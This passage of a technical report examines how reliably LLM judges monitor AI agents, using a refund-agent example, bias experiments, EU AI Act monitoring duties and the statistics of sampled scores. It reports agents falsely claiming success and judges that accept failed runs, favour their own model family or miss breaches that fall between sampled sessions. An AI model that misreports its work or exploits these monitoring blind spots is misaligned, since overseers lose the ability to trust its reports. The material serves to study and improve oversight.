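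Other clauses set a vague standard, such as "escalate if the customer seems distressed". Luo and colleagues had people label borderline safety cases twice, once strictly and once leniently. GPT-4.1 matched the strict labels on 78% of runs and the lenient ones on 90%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the strict labels on 83% and the lenient ones on 74%. Which model is the better judge depends on how strict the company means to be. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), ambiguous items make up only about 10% of this benchmark, but difficult cases are often the ones a company most wants to get right.

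Labelled examples can convey part of such a standard. With AgentAuditor's examples in the prompt, both models became more accurate on both the strict and the lenient labels, and the gap between the two narrowed from 12 to 7 points for GPT-4.1 and from 9 to 6 for Claude. This suggests that a company with a vague clause should collect decided cases as well as refine the wording. Collecting cases doesn't help with norms that experienced staff follow but nobody has written down or labelled, which Cao and colleagues say their method can't cover.

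A rule can also span several sessions. Suppose the company allows each customer three goodwill refunds a year. A fourth refund would break the rule, but each of the four could look correct in its own session, and Amazon's judges receive at most one session at a time. Sampling makes the breach even harder to detect. If the service scores a random 10% of sessions, the chance that it scores all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. A query of the payment records would find the breach, but that would be a separate check on a different data source.

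Unequal treatment is hard to detect for the same reason. An agent that demands extra proof from customers with foreign names may have a plausible reason each time, so the pattern appears only when someone compares many conversations.

### Scanning for sensitive data

Fixed patterns work well for sensitive data that has a strict format. A payment card number has a known length, opening digits that identify the card network, and a final digit calculated from the others. To verify the number, a program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, which makes 30. Changing any single digit gives a total that is not a multiple of ten. The calculation takes very little computing time,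 so a service can scan every reply instead of a sample.

False alarms still occur because one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check-digit test. If a company used 16-digit order numbers, the program would flag many of them unless it also checked the opening digits. US social security numbers are harder to identify because they have nine digits and no check digit, so more unrelated numbers fit the pattern.

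The scanner will also miss a card number that the agent writes out in words, splits between two messages or puts in an image. Names, home addresses and medical details have no fixed format, so finding them takes a language model or another trained classifier, whose errors again need to be measured.

Even when a check correctly matches personal data in a reply, there may be no breach. The refund agent can properly confirm a delivery address to the customer who lives there, but sending the same address to a stranger is a serious failure. A more useful check would compare any address in the reply with the record of the customer the agent verified in that session. It should also cover tool inputs, because an agent can leak a card number by copying it into an escalation note even if its reply contains nothing sensitive.

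### What European law asks for

Some organisations will need monitoring records for a regulator as well as for their own managers. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act's requirements. Providers are broadly the companies that develop the systems or market them under their own name. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the systems.

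A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed high-risk areas include recruitment, creditworthiness, education, and pricing in life and health insurance. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore more likely to be high-risk, even if it runs on the same platform and uses the same shared evaluators.

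The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers must still plan their monitoring, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they no longer have to follow a template from the European Commission.

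It is less clear whether the monitoring duty was also postponed. The postponement that Legal 500 describes covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but the duty is in Article 72, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. If that reading is right, providers of that AI must already monitor their systems, although the main requirements they would monitor against don't apply until 2028.

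Systems on the market before the new dates fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Agents could easily lose this exemption, because developers often change their models, tools and instructions. IPEX, an information exchange for European parliaments, lists guidelines on substantial modification and post-market monitoring as still in preparation.

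A sampled score could be useful evidence under Article 72 because it can document that the provider monitored the system regularly, which criteria the provider applied and how the results changed. If the provider has also measured the evaluator's recall and false-alarm rate, the score can help estimate how common a particular breach is.

An average score from a sample of runs can't show that the agent treated a particular applicant properly, unless that applicant's run was in the sample and the verdict was right. A rare breach may never appear in the sample, and a score from traces can't cover requirements such as the quality of training data. If the provider requires a person to review every rejection, a code-based check can look for a recorded review in every run, which is much better evidence that the rule was followed than an average from a sample.

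## Experiments on bias and inconsistency in LLM judges

Unlike planting a fault, which should change a judge's verdict, testing for bias means changing something that should not affect it, such as the length of a reply, and counting how often the verdict changes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described biases related to an answer's position and length, and a preference for answers from the judge's own model. Later studies have described many more biases, but most asked the judge to pick the better of two answers. A monitoring service usually scores one run at a time, so only some of these biases can affect its dashboard.

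### Order of presentation

To test for order bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers twice and swap their places the second time. Judges also change some verdicts by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, corrected for this by sending each unedited prompt twice and calculating an excess:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a plain repeat

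If swapping the answers changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, the excess is 6 points.

The experiments covered five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their excess for order was at most 6 points, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges. The experiments also covered eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The typical LLM judge costs 37 times as much, so a service that scores every session might well choose a decision model. But all eight had an order bias, which reached 24 points in one of them.

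Some fairly recent LLM judges also show position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Its choice depended on the order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of these it picked the second summary both times. But when the same model compared chatbot answers in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), its choices were only 4 points from an even split between first and second place. A judge that passes an order test on one kind of material may therefore fail it on another.

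This bias arises only when a judge compares runs, as when a team asks it which of two versions of the refund agent handled a case better. Single-run scoring has a similar but smaller problem, because the order of the score options and of the criteria in a rubric can also affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test for both effects, which rotates the options or criteria so that each appears equally often in every position. A service that puts several criteria into one prompt could run the same test on stored traces.

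### Length and tone

Researchers isolate the effect of length by padding an answer with text that adds nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, but all five of the 2026 judges favored the better answer less when it was padded. The direction of the bias also varies between model families. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, preferred padded answers, a Claude model preferred the shorter ones, and padding had little effect on GPT-4o.

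Norman and colleagues instead measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. These results can both be right, since ordinary answers are often longer because they contain more. A judge that rewards completeness and penalizes padding could therefore show almost no correlation overall.

Tone has a larger effect. When Lukassen and colleagues used cheerful, sad, angry or fearful versions of the better answer, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 LLM judges were about as susceptible. Some of this effect may be justified, since a language model wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear.

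These experiments tested only pairs of answers, but both biases could also shift the score of a single run, since neither depends on a second answer. If the refund team shortens the agent's replies, the agent's helpfulness score might change even though it handles refunds exactly as before. Length and tone probably matter less when the judge answers a narrow question such as "Did the eligibility check come before the refund?"

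### The judge's own model family

A judge that gives high scores to its own model family's answers might be biased, or the answers might be good. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having judges from four families of freely downloadable models compare answers from all four, then checking how support for each family's answers changed with the judge. On average, a family got 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the others (range 3.4 to 8.4). The cruder method of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest would have given Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi almost none, largely because Qwen's answers were better.

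Text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token. Accounting for this removed 61% of the measured effect, so familiarity with the style may explain much of it. That would also explain why hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to monitoring, because its judges scored one output at a time on yes/no criteria. A program could verify every criterion, such as whether a text contained no commas or a piece of code passed a particular test. Pombal et al. calculated the share of failed criteria that each judge wrongly marked as met, then divided the share for the judge's own outputs by the share for outputs from unrelated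 models.

On coding tests, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's ratio is less dramatic than it looks, because a ratio of 20 is possible only if the model wrongly passed at most 5% of the tests that unrelated models had failed. On simple writing instructions, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and only two were statistically clear.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code, it may misread it again when judging and miss the fault, which hides it from someone reading a dashboard just as favouritism would. To tell these causes apart, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends comparing a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

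Evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker for agent runs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reanalysed judges' verdicts on 1,106 runs from AgentRewardBench. A Claude judge accepted failed runs by a Claude agent 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only 3 of 14 such comparisons showed a clear difference in either direction. *CAREBench* (2026) found modest leniency towards the judge's own family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 when they judged the safety of single responses.

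Even a moderate bias of this kind would be hard to see on a dashboard. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund cases, the evaluator missed 20 of the 100 faulty runs. If the company rebuilt the agent on a model from the judge's family, and the judge became 1.5 times as likely to pass a faulty run, it would miss 30. Recall would fall from 80% to 70%, but the pass rate would rise only from 87.5% to 88.5%.

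### Leniency

A lenient judge passes many faulty runs but rarely fails a sound one. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this "agreeableness bias". To measure it, researchers compare judges' verdicts with known outcomes and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. On runs by agents that operate computers, *OSReward* (2026) found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, or about two for the strongest judges. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Judges relied on the agent's own account far more than on the screenshots.

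Li found much the same with code. Three judges read patches (proposed code changes) from 35 configurations of a coding agent without running the code, and Li compared their verdicts with software test results. The table shows the median across the 35 configurations.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted | Successful patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% | 13% |
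| GPT-6 Sol | 40% | 22% |

The judges were also more lenient towards better agents. On the same software issues, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. This is a correlation among public agents, but the likely reason is that a capable agent's failures look more like successes. An upgrade can therefore raise the judged score by more than the real improvement. In one upgrade, the share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8 and 9.6 points according to two of the judges. The judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order.

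It isn't clear how much the agent's own account leads judges to accept failures. Li showed judges the agent's final message in a randomly chosen half of a separate test and found no effect on how often they accepted failures. This doesn't fit well with the explanation in *OSReward*, but the tasks were different, and a claim of success may carry more weight when the judge's other evidence is a large set of screenshots.

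Some of the judges' apparent errors may not be errors. On τ-bench, one of Li's judges preferred the customer-service agent with the benchmark score nine points lower, because it penalised the other agent for a procedural habit that doesn't affect the score. A company that cares about procedure might agree with the judge.

LLM judges can be strict as well as lenient. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges tended to score below the human raters. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had three leading models score the same conversations for psychological safety, and their mean scores were 4.56 for Gemini, 4.05 for GPT-5 and 3.67 for Claude. A company that switched its judge from one of these models to another could see its scores change more than they would from most improvements to its agent.

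Judges can also be swayed by claims about how well the agent did, usually more by claims of failure than by claims of success. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted claims that the agent had done well or badly, always contradicting the judge's original verdict. On database tasks, claims of failure overturned 61% of the correct verdicts they contradicted, while claims of success overturned 34%. Claims of failure had the larger effect on four of the five datasets. Transcripts from a refund desk contain many claims of failure, because customers who don't get their money back tend to say that the agent was useless.

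### Prompt wording, rating scales and repeated runs

All LLM judges are sensitive to how a service presents the question, and this affects judgments of single runs as much as comparisons of pairs. When Lukassen and colleagues gave decision models the same text in a different layout, about 5% of verdicts changed. When an identical prompt was repeated, LLM judges from 2026 changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts on real user questions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numeric scales and found that judges agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale.

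If the prompt stays fixed, much of this may act as a stable offset, so a trend can still be informative. But if someone rewrites the rubric mid-quarter, the new wording can itself make scores jump. Scoring the same stored traces with both versions would show how much of a jump is due to the wording. The same method would show the effect of a software update like the one at the refund desk.

Repeatability is easy to measure, but a repeatable judge can still be biased. Norman and colleagues found that the most repeatable of their judges, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest order bias. Its agreement with itself was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it made the same mistake nearly every time. They also found that a judge could move by up to 14 places in the ranking when they switched benchmarks, so a judge's position on a public leaderboard is a poor reason to trust it with refunds.

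### BabelJudge and judging in several languages

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, offers a way to test judges in many languages without human labels. It starts with a good reference answer and damages it, so the original should be the better of the two. There are five kinds of damage:

- cutting off the final sentences
- shuffling the sentences
- changing the numbers
- removing names and similar words
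- padding the answer with repeated sentences.

KC applied each at two strengths to ten answers per language and showed the judge every pair in both orders, which gave 200 verdicts per language. The judge was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, small enough to run on a personal computer.

The results combine into one reliability score:

*R* = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × consistency) × (1 − 0.8 × |*d*|) × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2*v* − 1))

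Consistency is the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders. The order gap, *d*, is how much more often the judge chose the original when it came first than when it came second. *v* is the share of padded pairs in which the judge preferred the padded version.

| Language | Accuracy | Consistency | Order gap | Preferred the padded answer | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.815 | 0.630 | +0.070 | 0.075 | 0.700 |
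| Hindi | 0.835 | 0.670 | +0.090 | 0.250 | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 0.770 | 0.640 | −0.040 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 0.660 | 0.480 | −0.080 | 0.175 | 0.550 |

In Swahili, swapping the answers changed the verdict on more than half of the pairs. KC proposes 0.65 as the minimum for unsupervised use, and only Swahili falls below it.

KC argues that accuracy understates the gap between Hindi and Swahili, and reports a 23-point gap in reliability. But the figures in its table give a reliability gap of 16.4 points, slightly less than the 17.5-point gap in accuracy. The penalty for preferring padding also never applied, because it starts only when *v* exceeds one half.

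The samples are also small. The apparent bias toward padded answers in Hindi rests on 10 verdicts out of 40, compared with 3 out of 40 in English. The edits may also do unequal damage across languages, since removing capitalised words makes little sense in Hindi or Arabic, whose scripts have no capitals. The Swahili result is a good reason to test a judge in Swahili, but it is weak evidence about larger judges.

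*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage an agent's run. The refund examples here are invented.

| Edit | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Change the value of one argument | The refund call has the order number backwards |
| Swap a tool for another from the same run | A second order lookup replaces the policy lookup |
| Insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist | The agent calls a "warranty scanner" |
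| Remove a required argument | The refund call has no order number |
| Add a nonsense argument | The refund call includes a favourite colour |
| Drop a step from the middle | The eligibility check is missing |
| Alter a tool's result | The eligibility tool authorises $27 instead of $72 |
| Cut the run off halfway | The run ends after the policy lookup |
| Repeat steps | The agent looks up the order three times |

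The last edit tests whether a judge prefers longer runs. KC reports no results for any of the nine edits, and the design has weaknesses. It changes the written record without rerunning the agent, so after the altered tool result the agent would still pay $72 for no visible reason. A nonsense argument may do no harm. The judge also sees the good and bad runs side by side, which is impossible in a live service. A team could still use the nine edits for monitoring if it had the judge score each version separately and then calculated paired discrimination.

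A judge's uneven accuracy across languages matters to a central service because its dashboard compares all markets on the same scale. Suppose a company's English and Swahili refund agents both mishandle 10% of cases. If the judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate in English, it flags 12.5% of the English runs. If it has 60% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate in Swahili, it flags 19.5% of the Swahili runs, and the Swahili agent looks much worse. If recall in Swahili is 60% but the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, it flags 10.5%, and the Swahili agent looks better than the English one even though the judge misses more of its faults.

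So a manager can't guess the direction of the error. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges scoring one text at a time gave lower marks in languages with little training data, which suggests that the Swahili agent would more often look worse than it is. The only way to find out is to have Swahili speakers label a sample of the Swahili runs.

### Errors that judges and agents share

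A judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the figure was 60% on some benchmarks. With four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree about a third of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

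Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that LLM judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Suppose the policy allows returns within 30 days and the refund agent takes this to mean working days. A judge built on a similar model may read the policy the same way and pass the run. There is little direct evidence of this in agent runs, since Li's results are mixed, but GPT-5's leniency towards its own failed code is what we would expect if judges shared such errors.

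Kohli measured how far shared errors reduce the value of a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a faithfulness judge does when it compares a reply with a tool result. Each item had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

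where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *φ* at 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to do that less than once.

Choosing more varied judges has only a limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated nearly all of a decision model's most confident mistakes, even when they reasoned at length. Because judges share errors, their unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

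### Remedies and the biases they address

| Remedy | Bias it targets | Where it helped | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no criteria for one output | Order, rating scale, own family | Less own-family bias than when judges chose between two outputs (Pombal and colleagues) | About as much own-family bias as with a numeric score (Pombal and colleagues) |
| Asking in both orders | Order | Up to 3.8 points more accuracy for decision models, at twice the cost (Lukassen and colleagues) | 6.5 to 11.1 points less accuracy for three judges on deliberately tricky pairs (*Judging the Judges*) |
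| A panel from several families | Own family | Less own-family bias, with equal or better accuracy (Pombal and colleagues) | Best single judge ahead of the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two of three tasks (Kohli) |
| Calibration on human labels | Leniency | Labelled examples in the prompt reduced both missed faults and false alarms (Luo and colleagues) | Correcting with an older agent's error rates raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points (Li) |

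Pombal and colleagues found that judges favored their own model family more on yes/no criteria that describe a failing than on those that describe a merit, and more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. "Every claim in the reply matches a tool result" may therefore be a safer criterion than "The reply contains an invented promise".

The two results on panels are compatible. Pombal and colleagues found that the benefit came mainly from including good judges, and Kohli found that weaker judges could outvote the best one. Until a team has labelled some runs, it can't know which judge is best, so a panel may be a reasonable precaution. A panel won't fix leniency if every judge on it is lenient. *Beyond Consensus* tries to address this by letting a minority of judges veto a pass, but reports that even the best version of this rule is limited by how poorly judges recognise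 wrong outputs. Taking several votes from one judge helps even less, as the three-sample vote at the refund desk showed.

Li's result on calibration follows from the finding that better agents produce more convincing failures. A judge's error rates measured on last year's agent don't apply to this year's, and correcting with them can increase the error. The labels have to come from the agent now in use, so calibration has to be repeated when the agent changes.

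Giving the judge a reference answer has the least evidence behind it. Norman and colleagues list reference answers among the design choices that can change a judge's biases, but they used a single prompt, so they couldn't measure the effect. Reference answers are rarely available for live traffic, and showing one to a judge can mislead it, as in OmniStepBench.

Adding a code-based check may help more than adding another language model, because a program that compares two amounts is unlikely to share a model's misreadings. Ghafouri's health-record experiments suggest the same.

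## The statistics of a monitored score

An LLM judge that misses some faults and raises some false alarms can still produce a useful number, as an imperfect medical screening test does. But the share of runs it flags differs from the fault rate, and the proportional difference is largest when faults are rare.

### What the flagged share contains

Let *p* be the fault rate, *s* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The flagged share, *q*, combines the faulty runs that the judge catches with the sound runs that it flags by mistake:

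*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the refund agent mishandles 2% of its cases, and the judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 cases, the judge flags 16 of the 20 mishandled cases and 49 of the 980 sound ones. The dashboard shows 65 flags, or 6.5% of cases, and only about a quarter of those flags are correct.

The flags are still useful to a reviewer, who would find 16 faults in the 65 flagged runs but only one or two in 65 random runs. The 6.5% flag rate is much less useful as a measure of the agent, because the judge would flag 5% of runs even if the agent made no mistakes.

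The flagged share also responds weakly to changes in the fault rate. If the fault rate rose from 2% to 4%, the flagged share would rise only from 6.5% to 8.0%. Each extra percentage point of faults adds *s* − *f* points of flags, here 0.75. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags sound and faulty runs equally often.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw scores make good agents look worse than they are and poor agents look better. With the rates above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a fault rate of 20%. The dashboard overstates the number of faults when the true rate is lower than that, and most companies would hope to be well below it.

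### How often a flag is right

Mohammadi calculated the precision of the refund-desk judges if 5% of traffic were faulty. The step judge's precision would be 1.00 at its observed error rates, but 0.55 if its false-alarm rate were at the upper limit of 3.6%. The reply-only judge's precision would be 0.09, so a reviewer would open about 11 flagged runs to find one fault.

Narrowing this range takes many sound runs. The step judge would have to score about 740 of them without a false alarm to bring the upper limit down to 0.5%. Its precision would then be at least about 0.90, assuming the same recall.

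Making a judge more sensitive can also lower its precision. When Mohammadi counted a run as flagged if any of the voting judge's three samples flagged it, recall on invented promises rose from 16% to 36%, but precision at a 5% fault rate fell from 0.82 to 0.70.

Another approach is to fix the number of runs that people review and send them the most suspicious ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compares two ways of selecting runs in which the agent may have falsely claimed success. For the same amount of review, a small classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the strongest LLM judge. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, and the judge took four seconds. Neither was precise enough to use without human review, and such a classifier must be trained on labelled runs.

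### Working back to the fault rate

Rearranging the formula gives the fault rate in terms of the flagged share:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With the right error rates, it recovers the refund agent's 2%: (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate:

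| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated fault rate when 6.5% of runs have flags |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.7% |
| 7% | −0.7% |

The true value can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that the assumed rates are wrong or that the sample was unusual. An error in the assumed recall matters much less here. Assuming 70% instead of 80% raises the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

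The same arithmetic applies when the manager's dashboard shows that 94% of last week's runs passed. If the judge has a 6% false-alarm rate, the agent may have made no mistakes. If the judge has 50% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent mishandled about 10% of its cases.

A team that knows its judge's error rates only roughly can still calculate a range for the fault rate. If the false-alarm rate is between 4% and 6% and recall is between 70% and 90%, a flagged share of 6.5% means a fault rate between 0.6% and 3.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more formal method that includes both error rates in the estimate and can let them vary by type of output.

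### What a sample leaves out

Suppose the refund agent mishandles five sessions in a week, and the service scores 10% of sessions with 80% recall. Each faulty session has an 8% chance of being flagged, so the chance that none is flagged is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. Better judging wouldn't help much, since even with perfect recall, the service would miss all five 59% of the time.

The agent would have to make about 36 such mistakes for a 95% chance of at least one flag. At the step judge's 18% recall on invented promises, the chance of missing all five would be 91%.

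Sampling is better suited to estimating averages than to catching rare events, but an average from a small sample is still noisy. With 1,000 sessions a week, a 10% sample gives 100 scores, so a flagged share of 6.5% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points. That is far too wide to show the 1.5-point rise that a doubled fault rate would cause. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the service would need about 4,700 scored sessions before the change and as many after it. At a 10% sampling rate, that means roughly 47,000 sessions of traffic in each period.

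A possible compromise is to score every answer with a cheap judge and only a sample with an expensive one. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested this on streams of chatbot answers with a simulated drop in quality on one topic. The combination detected the drop at 21% to 43% of the cost of using the expensive judge on every answer.

### Thousands of scores at once

A company with 200 agents and 13 evaluators has 2,600 scores to watch. If each score has a 1% chance of a false alert in any week, the company should expect about 26 false alerts a week. Suppose ten scores really change that week and the alerts catch eight of them. Then 8 of the 34 alerts are real, which is about the same precision as the refund judge's flags.

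Stricter thresholds reduce false alerts but also delay or miss real ones. To keep the chance of any false alert in a week to 5%, a standard correction would allow each score a false-alert rate of only about one in 52,000. Waiting for an alert to repeat the following week is less strict. If the random variation in each week is independent, this cuts the expected number of false alerts from 26 a week to about one every four weeks, but delays real alerts by a week.

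These figures also hold only if the alert rule's false-alert rate is actually 1%. Many monitoring systems rerun a statistical test whenever a new score arrives, which gives a test designed to be run once many chances to raise a false alarm. Li tried this practice at the usual 5% level and found that it raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

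Watching one average for the whole company does not solve the problem, because the average barely moves when a single agent gets worse. If one agent's fault rate jumped from 2% to 42%, its own flagged share would rise by 30 points, but the average over 200 equally busy agents would rise by only 0.15 points. Li observed the same dilution across topics. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on one of them, while a monitor that tracked each topic separately did. A company therefore needs a separate score for each agent, and it probably makes sense to reserve the most sensitive alerts for agents that can do the most damage.

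### Correcting the score with human labels

To use the correction formula, a team has to measure its judge's error rates by having people label some runs. Lee and colleagues give a margin of error that accounts for the uncertainty in those measurements as well as in the live sample. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the judge's raw score almost never did.

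Estimating a low fault rate with a judge takes a discouraging number of labels. Suppose the service has scored 10,000 refund runs, and the team has measured the judge on 100 faulty and 100 sound runs. If the estimated fault rate is 2%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate. Labelling 2,000 sound runs instead of 100 reduces the margin to 1.4 points. If people had instead labelled 2,100 random live runs and ignored the judge, the margin would be 0.6 points.

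According to Lee and colleagues, the judge helps most when about half the runs are faulty, and its advantage grows as it becomes more accurate. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven beat labelling by people alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini beat human labelling alone. The method is poorly suited to a refund agent with 2% faults, even if its judge is good by ordinary standards.

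*Prediction-powered inference* uses the labels to measure how far the judge's average is from the human average on the same runs, rather than to measure recall and the false-alarm rate. It then subtracts that difference from the judge's average across all the traffic. Suppose people label 400 random runs and find 9 faulty ones, or 2.25%. The judge flagged 28 of the same 400, or 7%, so it overstated the fault rate by 4.75 points. It flagged 6.5% of all the traffic, and subtracting 4.75 points gives an estimated fault rate of 1.75%.

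When a judge makes many mistakes, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one based on the human labels alone. The usual remedy is to average the two estimates, giving the corrected one more weight when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels closely. With the refund judge's error rates, the best weight for the corrected estimate is about 0.24, which gives 2.1%.

The two methods rely on different things staying constant. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same traffic that it corrects, because the judge's average error changes with the fault rate. If the team labels runs in March and the fault rate doubles by June, the March correction is wrong even if the judge hasn't changed. The formula with *s* and *f* still works in June if those two rates haven't changed since March. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation in which only the share of correct answers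 differed between the labelled and unlabelled data.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the agent, its verdicts can at best double the value of the human labels, however many runs it scores. The reason is that the savings depend on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. If that correlation is *ρ*, then *n* labels are worth at most

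*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

random labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the agent's true pass rate, *ρ*² is at most one half.

They had new, powerful models in mind, but a reliable agent doing a routine task can also meet this condition. If the refund agent is right 98% of the time, the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people on 98% of runs or fewer. The table shows what 400 labels would be worth with the judge used so far (80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate), assuming it has scored unlimited traffic.

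| Fault rate | Judge's agreement with people | Does the proof's condition hold? | Most that 400 labels could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.7% | Yes | 489 |
| 5% | 94.3% | Yes | 601 |
| 10% | 93.5% | No | 745 |
| 20% | 92.0% | No | 914 |

At a 2% fault rate, the judge's verdicts increase the value of the human labels by less than a quarter, even with unlimited traffic. A judge can also agree with people often without reducing the number of labels needed. At this fault rate, a judge that passed every run would agree with them 98% of the time, but its verdicts would give no information about which runs were faulty.

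In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that a judge could cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A larger reduction is possible if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the agent. A judge that is wrong half as often could, at best, cut the labels needed to a quarter. The reduction may be larger still when judging is much easier than doing the task, as when a program compares a refund with the ledger.

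The proof also assumes that the team picks runs to label uniformly at random. The refund team can do considerably better by sampling flagged and passed runs separately. Suppose it labels 200 of each and finds 49 faults among the flagged runs and one among those that passed. Since the judge flagged 6.5% of all traffic, the estimated fault rate is 0.065 × 49/200 + 0.935 × 1/200, or about 2.1%. With the example's error rates, these 400 labels give about the same precision as 870 random ones. The margin of error is only approximate when the faults missed by the judge are so few, but the method is simple, and reviewers read many of the flagged runs anyway.

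### One calibration for many agents

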